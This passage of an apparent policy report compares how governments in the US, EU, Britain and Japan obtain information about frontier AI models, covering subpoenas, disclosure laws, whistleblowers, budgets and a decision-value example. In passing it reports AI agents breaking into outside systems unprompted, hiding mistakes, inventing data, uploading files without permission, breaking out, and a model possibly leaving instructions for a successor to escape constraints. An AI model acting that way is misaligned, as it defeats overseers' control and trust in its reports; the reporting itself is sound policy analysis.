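Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on almost any subject on which Congress could legislate. This power is broader than the FTC's, but the majority party controls it. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, could only write letters. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one letter gave OpenAI until 24 August to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two letters to the companies had 51 signatories in total and also called for hearings.

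Members of Congress who had asked OpenAI for key records received little. No committee is publicly known to have subpoenaed either company over the summer's incidents. If a company resists a subpoena, enforcing it can take months because Congress has to rely on prosecutors or the courts.

State attorneys general have had more success, at least with OpenAI. Because a non-profit controlled the company, its plan to restructure had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They examined the plan for about a year and let it go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments, including that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. The review gave the two officials an unusually close view of how a frontier developer was governed. They could not have reviewed most of OpenAI's rivals this way, because no charity controls them.

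With other companies, attorneys general rely mostly on consumer protection law. A group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A lawsuit lets them demand internal documents, but only those relevant to their claims, and the court may keep the documents confidential. California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack could produce more information about the company's agents, but the state has not published any findings.

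American authorities can therefore compel AI firms to disclose a lot of information, and the FTC has started to do so. On this measure, the federal government lags the EU mainly because it must use laws written for other purposes to ask about AI safety. It also has no single body that can question all the leading developers about the same risks and check their answers against the models.

### Britain and Japan

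The United Kingdom has no power to demand information that was designed for frontier AI. UK AISI cannot require a developer to answer its questions, and British regulators with legal powers can use them only within their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand information about the use of personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

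Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can demand information from online platforms and fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after the Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. But it said it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok service because of the way the Act treated chatbots. None of these regulators could easily demand the results of a company's test for biological weapons risk. Britain therefore has weaker powers to demand such information than the EU, and arguably than the United States, which at least has the Defense Production Act.

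Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, tells companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. When Grok's images caused an outcry in Japan too, the Cabinet Office asked X to make improvements. If X had refused, the government would have had to turn to other laws.

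## Published documents and whistleblowers

When a company publishes information about its models, officials in Washington, Brussels and London can all read it on the same day. Publication therefore narrows any gap in what governments know, and the US federal government benefits most because it has no right to regular filings. Officials can also learn from employees and outside researchers, who sometimes disclose what a company has left out.

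### What companies must publish

SB 53 relies more on published documents than on government filings. A large developer must post a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. The commitments in the framework are legally binding, as METR points out, and California can fine a company for breaking them. But the company writes the commitments itself, so a company with a vague framework has few specific commitments it could break.

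The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially updated one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The company can include this information in its system card, the document in which developers usually describe their tests of a new model.

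Outside evaluation is optional. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require AI firms to hire a third-party evaluator, then removed the requirement from the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

The EU requires less publication than California does. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, though they give the AI Office the full versions privately. European officials can therefore read everything that California makes companies publish, while American officials have no right to see what the same companies send to the AI Office.

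### What a private filing adds

Suppose a company releases a large model in California and the EU on the same day. In its California transparency report, the company could say that it assessed whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon, that it found the risk low, and that an outside laboratory took part.

Unlike the public document, the private model report for the AI Office would have to describe the model's architecture, explain how the company identified and analysed the risk, and justify the decision that the remaining risk was acceptable. Officials could then check the reasoning behind the company's published conclusion and ask about any weak step.

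The public version also leaves out most of what happens before release. California requires companies to summarize the risks from using their models internally, but those summaries go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

CSET wants every frontier developer to publish the specification it uses in training to define how a model should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. It also wants companies to publish enough evidence from their tests for outside experts to judge whether they are following their own frameworks, and to disclose who has access to the most powerful capabilities.

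CSET accepts that some information about capabilities and incidents may need to go to a government body first. Officials might want time to prepare before rivals learn what American models can do. But CSET warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad, and says that publishing even fairly sensitive facts lets people outside government respond to them.

### What companies publish by choice

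Much of the most detailed public information about the incidents of 2026 came from documents that no law required. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR and Redwood Research investigate it. Fischer and Presta note that Anthropic published a long report on its own models' breakouts.

OpenAI has also published other cases of its agents misbehaving. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, there had been more than ten incidents by the end of September. Agents had tried to break into outside organisations without being told to, and some of their targets were US government websites. Agents had also hidden their own mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to the public internet without permission.

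OpenAI had more such incidents than its rivals, but the reason is unclear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training, though he thought other companies were not much better. A company that looks harder for failures, or is more willing to disclose them, will also have more published incidents. Officials who rely on published cases can't easily separate these explanations.

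Companies also control what outside investigators can examine and publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with METR. OpenAI's new framework for reporting incidents is only company policy, which OpenAI can change.

### The Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), tries to measure how much companies publish. CRFM has scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's average, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

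Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, submitted a report on their flagship model. The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history. Neither shared any information about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concluded that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry.

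The average fell partly because the researchers added indicators, raised the standard for several others and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

The index is also only a rough guide to what governments need. It gives credit for disclosures about topics such as training data and environmental impact, so a company could score fairly well while publishing little about its models' hacking abilities. The models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, came out before California's SB 53 took effect, so the scores cannot show whether that law has worked. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper behind the scores, does consider how new laws might change them.

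### The White House Accord

The federal government's main response to the incidents of 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both signed the EU's Code, did not sign the accord.

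The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
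3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord created no new legal duty, although it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

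The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. SpaceX appears in place of xAI in this list. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

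The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might agree to leave out a major risk, or might have helped design the controls it was checking. Her criticism is a good one, though she has a commercial interest in stricter rules because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments.

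An Illinois law, SB 315, addresses some of this. From 2028, an auditor under the law must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

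Under the accord, by contrast, the findings go to the company's own board. Directors will probably learn more about their company's risks, but none of the four layers gives the government a copy of the audit. Officials can ask for one at their meetings with the companies, but the companies can refuse.

### Protection for employees

An employee can tell a government that a company's published account is wrong. SB 53 makes such reports more useful because a company that breaks its own framework is breaking the law, and its employees are the most likely to notice. But employees who speak up may lose their jobs, so the usefulness of this channel depends heavily on whom the law protects and where it lets them report.

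| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: catastrophic danger | Staff in California responsible for assessing or managing risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority over the risk |
| California: breaches of SB 53 or other laws | All staff in California | A government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate |
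| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, emergency management agency, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody specifically | No channel of its own |
| EU whistleblowing directive | Staff whose contracts fall under EU law | Competent authorities, including the AI Office through its online tool |

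In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. It protects risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. An engineer in another role has this protection only when reporting a breach of the law.

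SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff who work on risk report concerns anonymously inside the company. Illinois's SB 315 may go further in one respect. It amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees who disclose violations in good faith, and it does not specify who must receive the disclosure. METR thinks this could cover disclosures to the press or the public.

People who work for American companies can use the EU's tool, but whether the directive protects them depends on their contracts. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract would have to rely on Californian law or on a company's promise under the Code not to retaliate. SB 53 does not include foreign regulators in its list of recipients for warnings about catastrophic danger. It is less clear whether the AI Office counts as a "government agency" when an employee reports a breach of the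 law.

California and Illinois both protect covered staff who go to federal authorities, so the federal government can benefit from state laws that the administration opposes. Federal law has fewer protections specific to AI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or serious dangers from AI.

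CSET recommends a secure line that employees could use to tell CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security when a company's actions do not match its commitments or threaten national security. CSET also suggests paying whistleblowers, as some other sectors do, because reporting an employer can damage a career for years.

### What insiders and researchers have revealed

Most of the known warnings from inside OpenAI became public through the press. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them on the day of the accord. Business Standard reprinted part of the story as *OpenAI ignored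 employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some of its AI development. No public evidence shows that the employees' warnings reached a government before the newspaper printed them. After that, officials knew that the emails existed, and the Federal Trade Commission could ask for them specifically when it demanded documents from OpenAI about its security two weeks later.

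Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about the company's security even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The story followed OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room.

OpenAI whistleblowers have gone to the federal government at least once. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, alleging that the company's employment and severance agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. The complaint gave a federal agency an insider's account of the company, but it concerned employees' right to speak rather than a particular model or incident.

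Outside researchers have told governments more about the incidents themselves. After researchers disclosed the RubyGems case, officials could question OpenAI about it even though the company had filed no formal report.

Researchers can also find weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident. Some told the New York Times that they had found bugs that exposed OpenAI employees' internal messages, and other bugs that would have let them see the company's code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first ignored their findings, while Pusateri said the company acted quickly on such reports. Researchers who test a model without permission may lose their accounts or face legal action, so CSET wants a legal safe harbour for those doing valuable evaluations.

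## Whether governments can use what they receive

Information from an AI company helps a government only after someone able to judge it has read it and passed it to the people who decide. When OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach reached a public inbox, the Australian government had the information but could not act on it until somebody opened the email, understood it and told a minister. The same applies to model reports in Brussels and test results in Washington.

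Egan and colleagues applied this point to the US federal government, citing the independent commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission found that agencies already held the intelligence needed to anticipate the attacks, but each kept its own part and nobody saw the whole. Strict rules on who may read classified material further limit sharing. Much of what the US government learns about frontier models is classified or commercially confidential, so agencies could again fail to combine what they know.

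### Money and staff

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, receives $10 million a year. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios probably differ because Transformer also counted a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covers two years, so it brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff.

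Egan and colleagues gave UK AISI's budget for the 2026 financial year as $88 million, which roughly fits both ratios. They reported that the EU's AI Office had $54.2 million to begin operations and employed more than 100 experts. The European figures are harder to compare because the money was a one-off sum and only some of the staff work on the risks of the most powerful models. The AI Office also enforces copyright rules and promotes AI research and adoption in Europe.

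| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | $88 million for the 2026 financial year | $54.2 million to begin operations |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 100 experts, with a wider range of work |
| Where it sits | Commerce Department | Science and technology department | European Commission |
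| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, with fines |
| Evaluations of American models published in 2026 | None listed | Several, including Mythos | None announced |

Governments also pay much less than the companies they examine. In the 2025 budget request of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, the top AI evaluation job paid $164,000. In November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team. A budget of $10 million would cover about 60 salaries of $164,000 if the centre spent nothing on computing or anything else. Egan and colleagues recommended $59.2 million a year, partly so that the centre could attract better candidates.

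A larger budget has not solved this problem in Britain. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models and has advised the EU and the UK. He told Axios that several British officials had left for OpenAI in the middle of joint work, giving two weeks' notice or less.

The AI Office may receive more than it can check, because it has a legal right to more documents than either of the others. The CSIS estimates from May 2026 imply that about 18 models had passed the EU's compute threshold. If the office received one report and one update per model each year, it would have about 36 documents to read, which is manageable. But if Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the number of models past the threshold will grow at least fivefold by 2028. Checking a report against the model itself also takes far longer than reading it.

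### Skill without influence

CAISI is small, but Transformer reported that people in the field say it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions.

Even so, the centre played only a marginal part in the government's biggest decisions about frontier models. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before June's export controls took it offline, but Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the outcome. Presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders were competing to influence the decision, and nobody in the government had a legal duty to listen to the centre. The government had access to the model and staff who could interpret what they found, but no reliable way for those staff to inform the decision.

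Seven months earlier, Egan and colleagues had recommended that officials write "policy playbooks" for AI risks. A playbook would list the legal powers available for each kind of risk and the decision-makers who need to hear about it. It should settle disputes like the one over Mythos in advance.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judged it more influential within its own government. The institute supports regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

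Transformer also pointed to the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies choose what to put in these documents and the American centre may have shared findings that the companies could not publish.

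### Leadership and the White House

CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China (Khanna 2026).

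The White House has meanwhile become more involved in managing the centre. In the spring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the plan from The Information, which quoted a White House official blaming coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

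Critics fear that political staff could change or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June support the more hopeful view, at least on influence. The centre's experts had done the tests but were too far from the people making the decision, so moving some of them to the White House is sensible. Britain has done something similar by giving Leung a second job advising the prime minister. The other two bodies are not independent of politicians either. UK AISI belongs to a government department, and the AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also wants Europe to attract AI investment.

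UK AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders can compare what it found with what ministers did. CAISI's staff report informally and have no permanent director to defend their work, and the public sees little of it. None of these accounts describes an official altering a finding, but if an official did, outsiders would have almost no way to notice.

### The capacity that budget comparisons leave out

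CAISSI's $10 million is only part of what the US government spends on understanding AI. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Other bodies do the classified work. Executive Order 14409 assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the classified cyber benchmark, according to Senator Ted Budd's summary (Budd 2026).

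The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped to write October's federal advice on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, which employ nuclear weapons specialists, and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The TRAINS Taskforce connects these bodies with the testing centre. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

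NIST has also started a separate evaluation platform called AITE. Owners of unpublished datasets submit them with a meaningful task, and developers submit models to be tested on them. NIST was preparing the first evaluations for August when Defense One (2026) described the platform. Unpublished data is valuable because a model cannot have seen the answers during training.

Egan and colleagues also suggested using the country's 44 federally funded research centres, because the centres can take on long technical projects that agencies struggle to hire for. They still wanted the government to keep its own experts, since it has to limit how much secret work outsiders do.

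The NSA does not publish how many of its people work on frontier models, so outsiders can't calculate an American total. A fair comparison would also count GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre for the UK. The EU has no equivalent of the NSA and depends on its member states for most intelligence. Overall, the United States probably has more relevant expertise in government than either the UK or the EU, even though its specialised centre has the smallest budget of the three.

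Some of that wider capacity has shrunk. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office. Its acting director planned to hire 300 people to rebuild it. CISA is one of the three agencies that now ask AI companies to report incidents. Because it also protects critical infrastructure, it would have to both read the reports and act on the most serious ones.

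### Between agencies and to Congress

Egan and colleagues believe that no single agency can manage the national security risks of AI, so they proposed a permanent working group led by the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. They modeled it on the Cyber Response Group, which the Obama administration set up in 2016. Senior officials from across the national security agencies meet regularly in that group and can create a special unit to respond to a major attack, as they did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020.

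The administration has since created its own coordinators. In October it put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI, in addition to setting up the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he should be able to combine what they know with test results more easily. The administration has not said which officials receive those results, or whether an incident report that a company sends to one agency automatically reaches the others.

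Egan and colleagues also wanted the working group to report regularly to Congress, because agencies need Congress to give them new powers. Members of Congress have instead had to ask for information. Budd's letter of 26 June cited the Wall Street Journal as its source for the news that the testing centre had to stop publishing, which suggests that the administration had not told him.

Federal agencies may also receive California's incident reports, but SB 53 does not require the state's Office of Emergency Services to share them. Before sharing one, the office must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The office can share only the reports it receives, and California received none about the Hugging Face attack. Federal officials might still learn more from the company directly.

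### What the public can read

The pause officials imposed on the testing centre's public reports in June was meant to last while they implemented the president's order, according to Gizmodo. The centre has published some work since then, so the Associated Press was overstating when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. The centre's publications list on NIST's website also includes later work on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

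The last evaluation on the list devoted to an American model is a joint test with Britain that predates the centre's reorganisation in June 2025. So the pause may not have ended a regular series of reports on American models, but it probably kept the centre from publishing what it learned about Mythos and its successors.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and let businesses know about unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency and the centre to work together. Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had removed the centre's leaders, deleted information about its agreements with developers and blocked its reports. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply.

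Khanna was mainly concerned with Chinese propaganda. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. According to Khanna, the centre had dropped such findings from its latest evaluations. If so, the pause affected even work that the president had requested.

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help criminals, and a company may share less if it expects the government to publish its weaknesses. But publication helps a government use its own information. State officials, members of Congress and civil servants without security clearance can read a public report, and outside experts can point out its mistakes.

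UK AISI shows that a testing body can publish a good deal without losing access to models. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos was much better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks. The report gave people outside Anthropic and its partners an independent account of a model they could not use. In July UK AISI also compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, on narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

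The EU's AI Office publishes guidelines, templates and the Code of Practice, but it has announced no model evaluations of its own. Europeans who want a government's assessment of what an American model can do have to read the British government's.

### Between governments

American and British evaluators have continued to work together. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, they tested its hacking abilities and published a joint assessment a week later, before the date Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the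 whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the joint report gave the public a little information about what those models can do, mostly as group averages. It also gave both governments early warning of abilities that many more people may soon have. Egan and colleagues observed that abilities which first appear in the leading models soon reach cheaper and freely available ones.

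Governments cooperate more easily on a Chinese model than on an unreleased American one, as Washington showed in September when it asked to see new models before Britain did. The wider network of government testers, whose ten members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, mostly shares methods. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* sets out the ways to run tests that members agreed on and the questions they had not settled. Shared methods help one government trust another's results, but they do not oblige any member to share its own.

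The US government could in principle also see what American companies file with the European Commission. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality agreement is in place. CAISI might not qualify because it is not a regulator, so the US would probably have to name another agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to receive the information.

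## The argument that information should come before detailed rules

Governments want information about frontier AI partly to react to emergencies and partly to write better rules. Some researchers conclude that a government should first require developers to report information, and should restrict what they build or release only once it has learned enough to do so well. If these researchers are right, a government that receives no regular reports now will also write worse rules later.

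### The steps of the argument

To write a detailed rule, a regulator has to choose thresholds, tests and deadlines. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists what a regulator must know to choose well: how large and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what firms could do differently, and what each possible rule would achieve and cost. For frontier AI, officials would want to know whether a given amount of training compute predicts dangerous abilities, how long a good test for biological risk takes, and how quickly a company can normally tell that one of its agents has escaped.

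Firms hold most of these facts. Outside scientists can study a pollutant's health effects as well as industry scientists can, but they can't easily study a company's own products and processes. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted to know whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. Its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. Officials learned much more from patent applications in which the tobacco companies had described how they controlled nicotine levels.

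Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about AI in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Policymakers who can't see how developers design and use the technology can't decide what regulation should target, let alone create it. The paper points out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address general-purpose models. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can inspect new aircraft technologies, and financial regulators get privileged access to new financial products.

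In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason not to postpone a process rule, because the rule helps to produce the missing evidence. A mistake in a process rule is also likely to do less harm. A badly chosen compute threshold may keep a harmless product off the market if it triggers a ban, but it only creates unnecessary paperwork if it triggers a duty to register.

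A government can also repeal a reporting duty quickly, as President Trump did in January 2025. But Coglianese and colleagues note that a firm usually can't take information back once a regulator has it, and that the disclosure may also affect the firm's competitors.

On this argument, governments should collect information before they write detailed rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this position. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. It starts from what an international panel of experts called the "evidence dilemma": rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may act too late. The report recommends policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure,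 protection for outside researchers and incident reporting.

Bommasani and colleagues add that governments shouldn't put off this work, because early choices tend to last. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's self-copying program compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, but the underlying weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. A badly designed early rule may last too, which is a reason for caution about detailed rules.

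No major government has followed this order exactly. The EU put duties to report and to reduce risk in the same statute. California's SB 53 is closer, since it lets companies choose their own safety practices. The US Commerce Department's January 2024 survey was closer still, because it collected information without restricting what companies could do.

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 on 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The EU had adopted nine fully and five partly. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government AI institute. American states have since adopted several of the others, but the federal count would be much the same today.

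### A decision example

Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, offers a simple way to value information. An official estimates how well things will turn out if she decides with what she already knows, and how well they will turn out if she does more research first. The research is worth the difference, minus its cost. If no possible finding could change her decision, the research is worth nothing.

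Suppose a government must choose between a light rule and a strict rule for a new model, and believes there is a 0.2 probability that the model is dangerous. The losses in this example are illustrative. Under the light rule, society loses 100 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Under the strict rule, society loses 20 if the model is dangerous, because the rule prevents most of the harm, and 30 if it is safe, because the rule holds back a useful product. Without more information, the expected losses are:

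- **Light rule:** 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20
- **Strict rule:** 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28

The government should therefore choose the light rule and accept an expected loss of 20.

Now suppose the developer must report the result of a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. If 20 of 100 such models are dangerous, the test raises an alarm for 16 of them and misses four. It also raises a false alarm for 16 of the 80 safe models and clears the other 64.

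Half of the 32 models with an alarm are dangerous. The average loss across all 32 is 25 under the strict rule and 50 under the light rule, so the government should be strict with them. Only four of the 68 models without an alarm are dangerous. The average loss across all 68 is about 6 under the light rule and about 29 under the strict rule, so the government should keep the light rule for them. Choosing the rule this way lowers the average loss across all 100 models from 20 to 12, so the reports are worth 8 per model.

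Finally, suppose developers hide half of the alarms from dangerous models. The government sees eight of those alarms instead of 16, and applies the light rule to 12 dangerous models instead of four. It should still be strict when it sees an alarm, because a third of the models with reported alarms are dangerous. But the average loss rises to 18.4, and the reports are worth only 1.6 per model.

| Per 100 models | No reports, light rule | No reports, strict rule | Honest reports | Half of the true alarms hidden |
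|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, under the light rule (100 each) | 20 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Dangerous, under the strict rule (20 each) | 0 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Safe, under the light rule (0 each) | 80 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Safe, under the strict rule (30 each) | 0 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Total loss | 2,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 1,840 |
| Average loss per model | 20 | 28 | 12 | 18.4 |

If developers hide half of the true alarms, the reports lose 80 per cent of their value. Most of that value therefore depends on verification, and audits that stopped the hiding would be worth up to 6.4 per model. If developers hid ten of the 16 true alarms, the reports would be worth nothing. If they hid all 16 and the government still trusted the reports, the average loss would rise to 24.8, which is worse than having no reports, because the government would be applying the strict rule only to safe models.

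Nobody has measured the real quantities, and different numbers would give different results. Verification matters because of the assumption that wrongly leaving a dangerous model under the light rule does much more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. Anyone who rejects that assumption has less reason to pay for audits.

Reports are most useful to a government that is unsure what to do. With the losses in this example, the strict rule is better only if the probability of danger exceeds about 27 per cent. If just one model in 100 were dangerous, an alarm would raise the probability to about 4 per cent. The government would keep the light rule whatever the report contained, so the report would not be worth collecting.

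### What reporting has done in other industries

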